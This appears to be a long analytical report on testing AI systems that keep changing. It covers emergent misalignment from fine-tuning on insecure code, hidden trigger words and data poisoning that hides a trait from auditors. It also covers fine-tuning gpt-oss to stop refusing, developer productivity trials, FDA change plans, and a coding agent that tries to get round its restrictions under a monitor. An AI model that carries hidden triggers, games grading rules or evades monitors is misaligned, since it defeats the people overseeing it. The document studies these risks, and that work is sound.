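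To find the cause, they trained several comparison models:

- One kind learned from the same requests, answered with secure code.
- Another learned from the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.
- A third learned to stop refusing harmful requests.

None of these models became misaligned in the same broad way. The results from the secure-code models show that training on code is not enough to cause the problem. Insecure code is not enough either, since the models trained on requested flaws were trained on the same code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the training examples seem to show, because secretly giving someone a flaw they did not ask for looks malicious.

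The effect also differs from a loss of safeguards, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. A customer who repeated only the developer's refusal tests could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, every model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had seemed unaffected. They also trained models that misbehaved only when the request contained a trigger, such as a certain word, so ordinary questions would not reveal the problem.

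These experiments show that a narrow change can have broad effects, but not how often customers cause them. Few firms train a model on thousands of examples of sabotage, and most studies of the effect have used data written at least partly by other models. Betley and colleagues cite work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and further training on a smaller number of harmless examples reduced it. They also concede that alarming answers to their questions may not predict harm in practice. A customer with mostly sound data is probably safe from this failure, but the developer's tests of the original model cannot show which customers have sound data.

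Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning helped to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer might use such activity in the original model to find the subjects on which customers' versions are most likely to go wrong. The developer could not simply reuse the original's alignment scores, because fine-tuning usually changed them significantly.

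### Clean data that strengthens bad data

Mixing good examples with the bad ones to counteract them can backfire. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a harmless trait, answering in German. The effect relies on a model's ability to pick up a trait from a copy of itself through text that seems unrelated to the trait.

The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists. The copy never answered in German, even to Michael. Next they added lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The more of these they added, the more often the trained copy answered Michael in German. With 100,000 of them, it did so 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.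 Training for just as long on only the original 5,000 lists produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists work by providing a contrast. In the original 5,000, the name and the number task always appear together, so the data give no reason to connect the German with the name. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. The researchers express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the name:

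L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*ₖ))

- *n*ₚ and *n*ₖ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1.
- *a* and *c* are how strongly the training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name.

With 5,000 poisoned examples and the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, L is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, and stays at 3% if the clean examples are unrelated. (The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not evidence for the model.)

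The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on replies that gamed a grading rule, with special instructions that asked for such replies. When the model was trained only on these examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the special instructions, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. When clean examples made up most of the data, that rate rose to 15.7%, but the rate under ordinary instructions stayed at 4.5%.

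This makes training data hard to screen. An auditor who trained a model on the suspicious examples alone would find almost nothing, and so would one who tested the finished model under ordinary instructions. The result about mixed data is also less reassuring, because a model trained on a mixture can look safe on ordinary questions and still have a hidden trigger.

However, Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and a simple image classifier, on data they had built for the purpose. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data, and general-purpose data often produced little or no effect. Nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs by accident in customers' data.

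### Playing the attacker before release

A developer cannot test every future version of its model, but it can build some of the worst ones itself. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the exercise focused on whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

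*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

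The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it scored lower than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3. The hacking training made little difference, and o3 did at least as well on every test. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was also below it, and OpenAI released the model.

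This test sets a floor under the danger, because

worst result among the changes tried ≤ worst result among all possible changes

Treating the result as a ceiling also assumes that no attacker will do better than OpenAI did. That was reasonable for most attackers in August 2025, since OpenAI used its best training methods. It becomes less reasonable every year, because the weights stay available while everyone's methods improve. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so they may have underestimated what was possible even then.

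Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But if each new open model only has to be about as dangerous as the last, small increases can add up to a dangerous level without any one release looking decisive. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should consider the absolute risk too.

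The study tested a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training, with similar abilities, so even the starting point was not exactly the model that people downloaded. The tests measured how much the model could help an attacker. A study of this kind does not address how the model would behave if a well-meaning customer trained it carelessly.

### One third of the original computing

A customer who fine-tunes a model may also become legally responsible for the new version. The AI Act places its duties, including documenting the model, on the model's "provider". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification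 used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a customer fine-tunes it with 10²⁰:

threshold = (3 × 10²⁵) / 3 = 10²⁵

threshold / fine-tune = 10²⁵ / 10²⁰ = 100,000

The customer's job is below the threshold by a factor of 100,000. Even 100,000 such jobs might not reach it, because the guidelines do not settle whether repeated modifications add up, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The law firm advises customers to keep a running total.

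Emergent misalignment can result from still less training. Betley and colleagues also produced it in an open model with 32 billion parameters. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through 6,000 examples of 500 tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. If a customer cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into a model of that class, the Commission instead uses a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which is more than 50,000 times as much.

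A simple computing threshold has several advantages. Customers can calculate how much computing they will use before they start, without running any safety tests. More training usually changes a model more. Measuring the computing relative to what the original model's training used treats large and small models alike, since the same data takes more computing on a larger model. Most fine-tuning is harmless, so a rule that covered all of it would burden small firms with a lot of paperwork. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this as a reason for setting the threshold high.

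But the amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether a model is still safe. The best evidence of this is the secure-code comparison. Training on secure code and training on insecure code used the same 6,000 requests, and so roughly the same computing, yet only the insecure code produced a broadly misaligned model. A computing threshold low enough to cover the insecure-code training would also cover the secure-code training and a vast number of other harmless changes.

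The threshold is therefore easier to defend as a rule about who must write documentation than as a test of whether the risk has changed. A short behavioural test for any customised version offered to the public would address the risk more directly, though it would still miss many hidden triggers.

The guidelines are not binding, and the one-third figure is only an indicator, so a small modification with a large effect could in principle make a customer the provider. But the Commission describes the figure in its FAQ as the specific condition, and most customers will probably rely on that.

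When a modification falls below the threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for the modified model. Orrick reads the Commission's silence as leaving responsibility with the original provider, unless the customer sells the modified model under its own name. But the Act does not require customers to tell the provider what they changed. One reason the Commission gives for imposing duties for large modifications is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk. The effects of small modifications can also be hard to foresee, since emergent misalignment surprised even specialists.

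A provider can use contracts to require reports and audits from its customers. This is harder with open weights, because a model with strict terms could lose its legal status as free and open-source, along with some exemptions that depend on that status.

### Screening and recall

A company that hosts fine-tuning can check what its customers do. Microsoft screens the training data and rejects the job if it finds too much harmful content, such as hate, self-harm or violence. After training, it tests the new model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it.

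The check on the data could easily miss insecure code, which contains no hate or violence. The check on the finished model is more likely to detect emergent misalignment because it tests behaviour. But it would still have to include the right kind of question, and a trigger can defeat it, as Clarke and colleagues' experiments show.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the training data? | The host and the customer | Whoever does the training |
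| Who can block an unsafe version? | The host | Nobody, once someone has a copy |
| Can the developer withdraw a version later? | Yes | No |
| Can someone repeat an old test years later? | Only if the host still runs that version | Yes, on a saved copy |

Control over the weights may also determine who is legally responsible. The Commission considers it an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original provider has modified a model, and gives hosted fine-tuning as an example. A company that keeps the weights might therefore count as having modified the model, even though the customer supplied the data. The fine-tuned version would then be part of the company's own model, which it has to keep assessing.

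The host can also switch a version off. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists several fine-tuned versions of older models, including GPT-4, with a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. These retirements are routine, but the company could withdraw a dangerous version in the same way. Customers who have spent months testing a retired version must start again with a new one.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027, though models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Some of these customers may switch to open-weight models, where no host screens the training data or the resulting model.

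Open weights, such as GPT-2's, can't be recalled. The developer can release a safer successor, but attackers have no reason to switch. So, unlike with a hosted model, a mistake in the worst-case tests is permanent.

The same permanence is useful to researchers. Betley and colleagues used an open model to track how misalignment developed during training, checking it every ten steps, and anyone can repeat the work on identical weights. The original release of an open-weight model is the most reliably fixed version a tester can have, even though its developer can't control how people modify it.

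## Randomised trials of AI tools while the tools change

A researcher testing whether an AI tool helps people needs a comparison group who work without it, even when the tool uses a saved copy of an open model, which never changes. That group is becoming hard to recruit as AI spreads. METR, which has run some of the best-known trials of AI coding tools, changed the design of its trials in 2026 for this reason.

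### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. The participants were sixteen experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

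The researchers then calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

after adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. Across 246 tasks, allowing AI made the work take 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed that it had saved 20%.

Fixing the tasks in advance improved on earlier field experiments, some of which had counted lines of code or completed changes. An AI tool can raise both counts by writing wordier code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The trial was a framed field experiment in List's scheme, with real developers doing real work and knowing they were being studied. Becker and colleagues contrast it with a laboratory study in which programmers worked 56% faster with AI, but on a very basic web server. METR's developers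 could draw on far more knowledge of their own code than the AI could, and they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

The coin flip determined whether AI was allowed or banned, so the 19% is an average over whatever tools people used between February and June 2025. Those tools were improving quickly. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was believable for early 2025 but much harder to believe for later models. The ban was also not quite complete, because developers could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI.

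### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
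| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so chance could explain either result. But METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers now declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50% told METR they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

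Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, for an average saving of 30%. If she keeps half of those 40 out of a perfectly randomised trial, it will measure a saving of 22.5%, and if she keeps out all 40, it will measure 10%. The choice of whether to take part, which is List's participation term, usually raises a trial's result, but here it lowers it because taking part means giving up the tool half the time.

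Some developers also left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of his AI-forbidden tasks. This is a worse problem in principle, because it biases the comparison among the tasks that developers did submit. If developers give up on the hardest tasks only when they can't use AI, AI-forbidden work will look faster than it is. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

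METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. The true figure is likely higher, but how much higher is unknown, because the missing tasks are ones on which developers *expected* a large gain. In the first trial, developers expected AI to speed them up, and it slowed them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

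METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. It believes that developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more, but the tools and the pay changed at the same time, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The reluctance had begun in the first trial. The participant quoted above held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and one developer told the researchers afterwards that they would probably not take part again.

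### Comparing a new model with an old one

Researchers without a comparison group have to estimate how people would have performed without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the tasks in 5,305 coding sessions by seven METR staff. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they remembered how much the developers in the first trial had overestimated their own gains.

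Researchers can also compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used the dates on which 718 firms adopted AI coding tools. They found that programmers became more productive at writing code, but part of the gain never reached the firms' output because reviewing the code took longer. A trial that times single tasks could easily miss this loss.

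In July 2026, METR (2026) still described accurate experiments comparing work with and without AI as very difficult to run. It responded in November by no longer asking anyone to work without AI. The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4).

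This design removes the main reasons to refuse, since every participant gets a capable model and nobody chooses the task. It also defines the treatment far better than "AI allowed" did, but it answers a narrower question. The 1.8 figure compares two models on one task, and it would be the same whether Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as working by hand or no faster.

A researcher could multiply such results together. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand, and Fable 5 made them 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 did, then Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast as working by hand. But the two figures would have to come from similar people doing similar work, and any error in the older one would carry over into every later estimate. Becker and colleagues warned in 2025 that developers' unaided skills could decline as they used AI more, in which case AI would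 appear to help more without having improved. Once a company retires the older model, researchers can no longer test new models against it.

When an effective treatment exists, medical researchers have long tested new drugs against it, because giving patients a placebo would often be unethical. Unlike a drug, medical software may change during the trial.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Normally a manufacturer needs the agency's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves with new data, so in December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

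The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which the agency finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- *A description of the changes.* The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific modifications. It states whether each will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every hospital will get the same update or each will get its own.
- *A protocol for making them.* For each change, the plan sets out where the data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and with what scores, and how users will learn about the update. A version that fails stays unreleased.
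- *An assessment of their impact.* The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The combined assessment covers a danger that OpenAI met with GPT-4o, whose separate changes had each looked beneficial.

An FDA discussion paper from 2019 uses an alarm for intensive care patients to show the limits of a manufacturer's plan to retrain its software. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the software so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If retraining also enables the software to predict emergencies before they start, the manufacturer can't just start offering that feature, because it is a new medical claim that the FDA has not reviewed. The guidance generally requires a device to keep its intended use. Open-ended learning fits badly into such a plan because nobody can say beforehand what will change.

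Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. By law, the comparison must use the version of the existing device that the FDA originally cleared, not a later version made under a change plan. This rule prevents a series of small updates from gradually becoming the new standard.

Cursor's tests of each checkpoint were a similar gate, but Cursor wrote and applied its own criteria and did not commit in advance to a list of changes. A medical manufacturer that builds its product on another company's language model may have even less control. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a supplier's new model version can alter a regulated product's behaviour with no visible change to the product's code. Unless its contract fixes the model version, the manufacturer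 can hardly describe that change in advance.

A change plan is mainly a way of approving laboratory tests in advance. A new version may do better on stored scans with known diagnoses and still not help patients, for instance because doctors ignore it, so someone has to keep monitoring the tool after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

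Dolin and colleagues propose a formal test for a decline. If M₀ is the tool's performance before deployment and M₁ its performance afterwards, the hospital raises an alarm when the data show that

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where τ is the largest drop that doctors consider acceptable. They have in mind a fixed tool whose patients change. When the tool changes too, a hospital that has kept the old version can separate the two causes:

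M₀ − M₁ = (old tool, old patients − old tool, new patients) + (old tool, new patients − new tool, new patients)

Suppose an AI tool was 90% accurate on last year's patients. On this year's patients, the old version would be 84% accurate, and the updated version is 88% accurate. Accuracy has fallen by two percentage points because the change in patients lowered it by six and the update raised it by four, so going back to the old version would lower it further, to 84%.

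To get the 84%, the hospital has to run the old tool on new patients. It can do so in a silent shadow trial, where the software analyses real cases but nobody acts on its answers. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) recommend such trials, clinical pilots or staged rollouts before a full release. A shadow trial can't show how clinicians respond to the tool, though, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that people keep changing how they use a model as they gain experience.

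### Trials that update the model

In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025), Jacob Rosenthal, Ashley Beecy and Mert Sabuncu object to what they call the linear model, in which developers train a system, freeze it and then test it. They argue that this forces a trial to ignore one of the main strengths of modern AI, its ability to keep learning. They propose testing the whole system, including its users and the way it fits into their work. The AI model would keep learning from new data and feedback during the trial, while researchers monitored it continuously.

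Drug researchers already run adaptive trials, in which the protocol specifies in advance when they may change a dose or drop a failing treatment. The protocol for an AI trial could likewise specify what data the model will learn from, how often it will change, which tests a new version must pass before it reaches a patient, and what result will bring back the previous version. Updates would then be a planned part of the experiment, which they were not in METR's trials.

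If an AI tool can be updated during a trial, patients do not have to wait years for an improvement while researchers finish testing an outdated version. But a bad update could harm people quickly, so the researchers have to examine the results often, and frequent checking creates a statistical problem.

A researcher who tests once at the 5% level accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the treatment does nothing. Each further look gives chance another opportunity. With evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm grows like this:

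| Looks at the data | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

(Five entirely separate experiments would give 23%. Repeated looks do less damage because each includes the data from the looks before it.)

Sequential methods bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For five looks, the statistician Stuart Pocock's rule uses a threshold of about 1.6% every time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is extremely strict at first and relaxes later, with thresholds of about 0.1% at the second look, 0.8% at the third, 2.3% at the fourth and 4.1% at the last. Many medical trials prefer it because it makes stopping on weak early evidence unlikely, and a trial that runs to the end loses little statistical power. Newer "anytime-valid" methods let researchers look as often as they like, but give wider margins of error.

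These rules control false alarms about a treatment that never works. They do not show which version worked. Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne published a method in 1994 that makes this plain. The researchers divide the trial into two stages and may change the treatment in between, even because of what they saw in the first stage. They calculate a separate p-value from the new patients in each stage (the probability of a result at least that favourable if the treatment did nothing) and multiply the two. At the 5% level, they declare success if

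p₁ × p₂ ≤ 0.0087

Suppose version 1 gives p₁ = 0.004 and version 2 gives p₂ = 0.70. The product is 0.0028, so the trial succeeds, although there is no sign that version 2 helps anyone. A positive result means only that at least one version worked, not necessarily the later one, which the hospital will be using.

### Comparison groups from the same months

Researchers can estimate the effect of version 2 by itself only if they compare its users with people who went without the tool during the same months. In a hypothetical trial, doctors working without AI miss 10% of tumours from January to June. The hospital then hires more radiologists, and from July to December the doctors without AI miss 6%. Version 2 arrives in July, and doctors using it also miss 6%. If the researchers compare these doctors with the whole year's control group, which missed 8% (given equal numbers of tumours in each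 half), version 2 seems to prevent a quarter of the errors. A comparison with the control group from July onwards shows no benefit, because both groups missed 6%.

Reusing old controls can distort a comparison, although it costs nothing and makes the comparison group larger. It is most tempting when the current group is disappearing, as METR's was. If METR had compared late-2025 times with AI to early-2025 times without it, the result would have mixed the effect of newer tools with changes in the tasks, the pay and the people. Usual practice is also likely to change when AI is the treatment, since doctors in a control group may consult a chatbot on their phones.

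The same rule applies when a trial compares a new model with an older one. Both models have to be in use at the same time, by people randomly assigned to one or the other. METR's November pilot gave everyone a fixed task, so a change in the kind of work people do could not favour the newer model.

Comparing each version only with results from the months it was in use leaves little data per version. A 12-month trial with 6,000 patients and a new version every month has 500 patients per version, and the margin of error for each version is about 3.5 times as wide as for the whole trial. If versions changed at Cursor's pace, estimating the effect of every one would not be feasible.

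### One version or a rule for changing versions

A trial of a changing tool can still give a clear answer if the researchers decide beforehand what they want to estimate. One possibility is the effect of a single version, which they have to freeze for as long as the trial lasts. The other is the effect of a stated policy for updating the tool:

effect of the policy = sum over versions of (share of patients who got the version × effect of the version)

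This is the same kind of average as the misleading +4 in the earlier two-version example, but the +4 depended on an accident of timing. A written policy determines which versions patients get and for how long, and another hospital can follow the same policy.

With three groups running side by side, researchers can estimate both effects. The numbers here are invented:

| Group | Missed cases per 1,000 patients |
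|---|---|
| No tool | 40 |
| Version 1, frozen | 32 |
| Tool updated under the policy | 27 |

Version 1 prevents eight missed cases per 1,000 patients and the policy prevents 13, so updating prevents another five. Without the frozen group, the researchers would know that the policy works but not whether the updates contribute anything. Their contribution matters to a hospital deciding whether to accept updates, since every update also brings a risk.

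If everyone in the updated group of a policy trial depends on the same model, the researchers see only one of the sequences of updates that the policy could have produced, however many patients they enrol. Kongsilp's shopping agents, for example, collapsed in some runs but not in others under the same rule. If a medical model varied in the same way, a trial of 10,000 patients that happened to get a run without a collapse would report a precise but much too favourable result. The patients are also not independent of each other, because what the model learns from one affects how it treats the next.

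Researchers can deal with both problems by randomising hospitals instead of patients and letting each hospital in the updated group train its own copy. Twenty hospitals in that group would provide 20 sequences of updates, and the differences between them would show how much the policy's results depend on chance. This is expensive, and it works only for a tool that learns locally, because there is only one sequence to observe when a company sends the same update to all its customers.

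For the result to apply later, the manufacturer must also keep to the rule. An FDA change plan is close to such a rule, and a manufacturer could run a trial of the plan it submits to the agency. Makers of general-purpose chatbots rarely commit to anything so specific. A hospital can still run a sound trial of whichever version of ChatGPT is current, but the trial would measure what OpenAI chose to release during those months, and OpenAI may choose differently next year.

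## What pre-deployment evaluation can certify

A hospital can take months over a trial of an AI tool, and its control group shows what would have happened without the tool. A company deciding whether to release a model has less time and wants a broader conclusion, that the model is safe enough for everyone who will use it. How much outside testers can help depends on which version they get, how long they have it, and whether anyone must act on their findings.

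### Who tests, and on what terms

The main government tester in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now appears to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It relies on agreements with developers. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release.

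In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised a set of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced models can hack. An official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which checkpoint the government receives, how long it has to test it, or what follows from a bad result. A voluntary test cannot block a release by itself, but the government has other ways to stop a model, such as the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June.

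The centre is supposed to be independent within the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were reporting informally to a White House office by November, which raised doubts about that independence.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has also tested models with the companies' cooperation. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results afterwards. The institute's researchers have also promoted safety cases. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that these can help show decision-makers that a system is safe.

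Private evaluators mostly test a checkpoint through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model on the company's own computers, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. That can reveal a lot about what the model is able to do. It reveals very little about whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved at work. In 2026 a few evaluators therefore began working inside the companies:

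| Assessors | Time | What they examine | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Monitoring of Anthropic's own agents | Only part of the monitoring |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days | What OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident | No chance to question the model involved |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
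| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests, on a handful of models | No publishing of results on internal-only models |

In three weeks at Anthropic, METR found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, so even a short visit can be worthwhile. During the six days at OpenAI, the evaluators could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

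None of these assessors is known to have the power to stop a release or a training run. The companies' policies also let them decide when to use outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it when "available and feasible".

### When a changed model needs a new test

The companies' rules on retesting differ mainly in what triggers a new assessment. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires one when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or when a change such as allowing fine-tuning makes the old reports inapplicable. Anthropic relies more on a schedule of regular Risk Reports, and Google DeepMind's only fixed deadline is a new model's first external deployment.

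The EU's Code of Practice combines these approaches. A developer that signs it must revise its assessment when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change, the developer should finish the new assessment before releasing it. The developer must generally also update the assessment every six months for its most capable models on the market. The code also requires qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

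OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more flattering without making it dangerously more capable, so a trigger based on capability would probably have missed it. The EU's rule could in principle have caught it, but only if OpenAI had realised beforehand that flattery was a safety problem. A fixed testing schedule doesn't require that foresight, but it can be very slow. At Cursor's fastest pace, a developer would release nearly 900 versions in six months.

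### A limit that applies even to a fixed model

Suppose nobody ever changes the model. A tester gives it 10,000 tasks, chosen at random from what people will really ask, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000

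At 100 million conversations a day, this rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000, or 60,000 if the grader detects only half of all failures.

More testing lowers the bound slowly, because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests. A company would need about 300 million clean tests to show, by counting alone, that its model fails no more than once a day. Even large replays of past conversations contain far fewer tests than that.

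A tester who knows which conversations could produce a failure can set a much lower bound. Suppose a certain dangerous reply can occur only when the user is in a mental health crisis, and one conversation in 1,000, or 100,000 a day, is of that kind. If the tester spends all 10,000 tests on such conversations and again finds no failures, the bound is 3 failures per 10,000 of them, or 30 a day instead of 30,000. These tests provide no information about failures in other kinds of conversations.

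This is the argument for using difficult, targeted prompts, even though they have been poor predictors of how often a model fails in ordinary use. A model can score well on such prompts and still fail unexpectedly, because the low bound holds only if the failure occurs where the tester looked.

Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model can do something at all. One success shows that it can, but repeated failures may mean either that it can't or that the tester gave it poor tools or too little time.

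If the old version passed 10,000 tests and the company runs only 1,000 on the updated version, which passes them all, the upper bound on the failure rate rises tenfold to 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 failures a day. Combining the two sets of tests would give a much lower bound, but that bound holds only if the old results still apply to the new version.

### Which results survive an update

Whether an old result still applies depends on what *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) calls projectibility. A result is projectible to particular unobserved cases if the evidence justifies extending it to them. No benchmark is projectible in general. For example, a model's score on legal questions may be a good guide to its answers on similar questions but a poor guide to its work for a law firm.

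Reynolds's main point concerns arguments with several steps. Good evidence for each step is not necessarily good evidence for the whole:

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference that applies C₁ and then C₂, and Warr means that the evidence is good enough for the intended use. To combine the two inferences, an evaluator has to check that they concern the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or justify any difference. Reynolds cites companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

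Reynolds is concerned with joining separate studies, but the same check could be useful for updates. If a company records what the evidence for each step was about, an update should reopen only the steps that it affects. Take an invented argument for letting staff use a coding agent:

1. The agent tries to get round its restrictions about 200 times a month.
2. The monitor catches 95% of those attempts.
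3. Someone responds to each alarm within ten minutes.
4. The agent's permissions limit the damage it can do in ten minutes.

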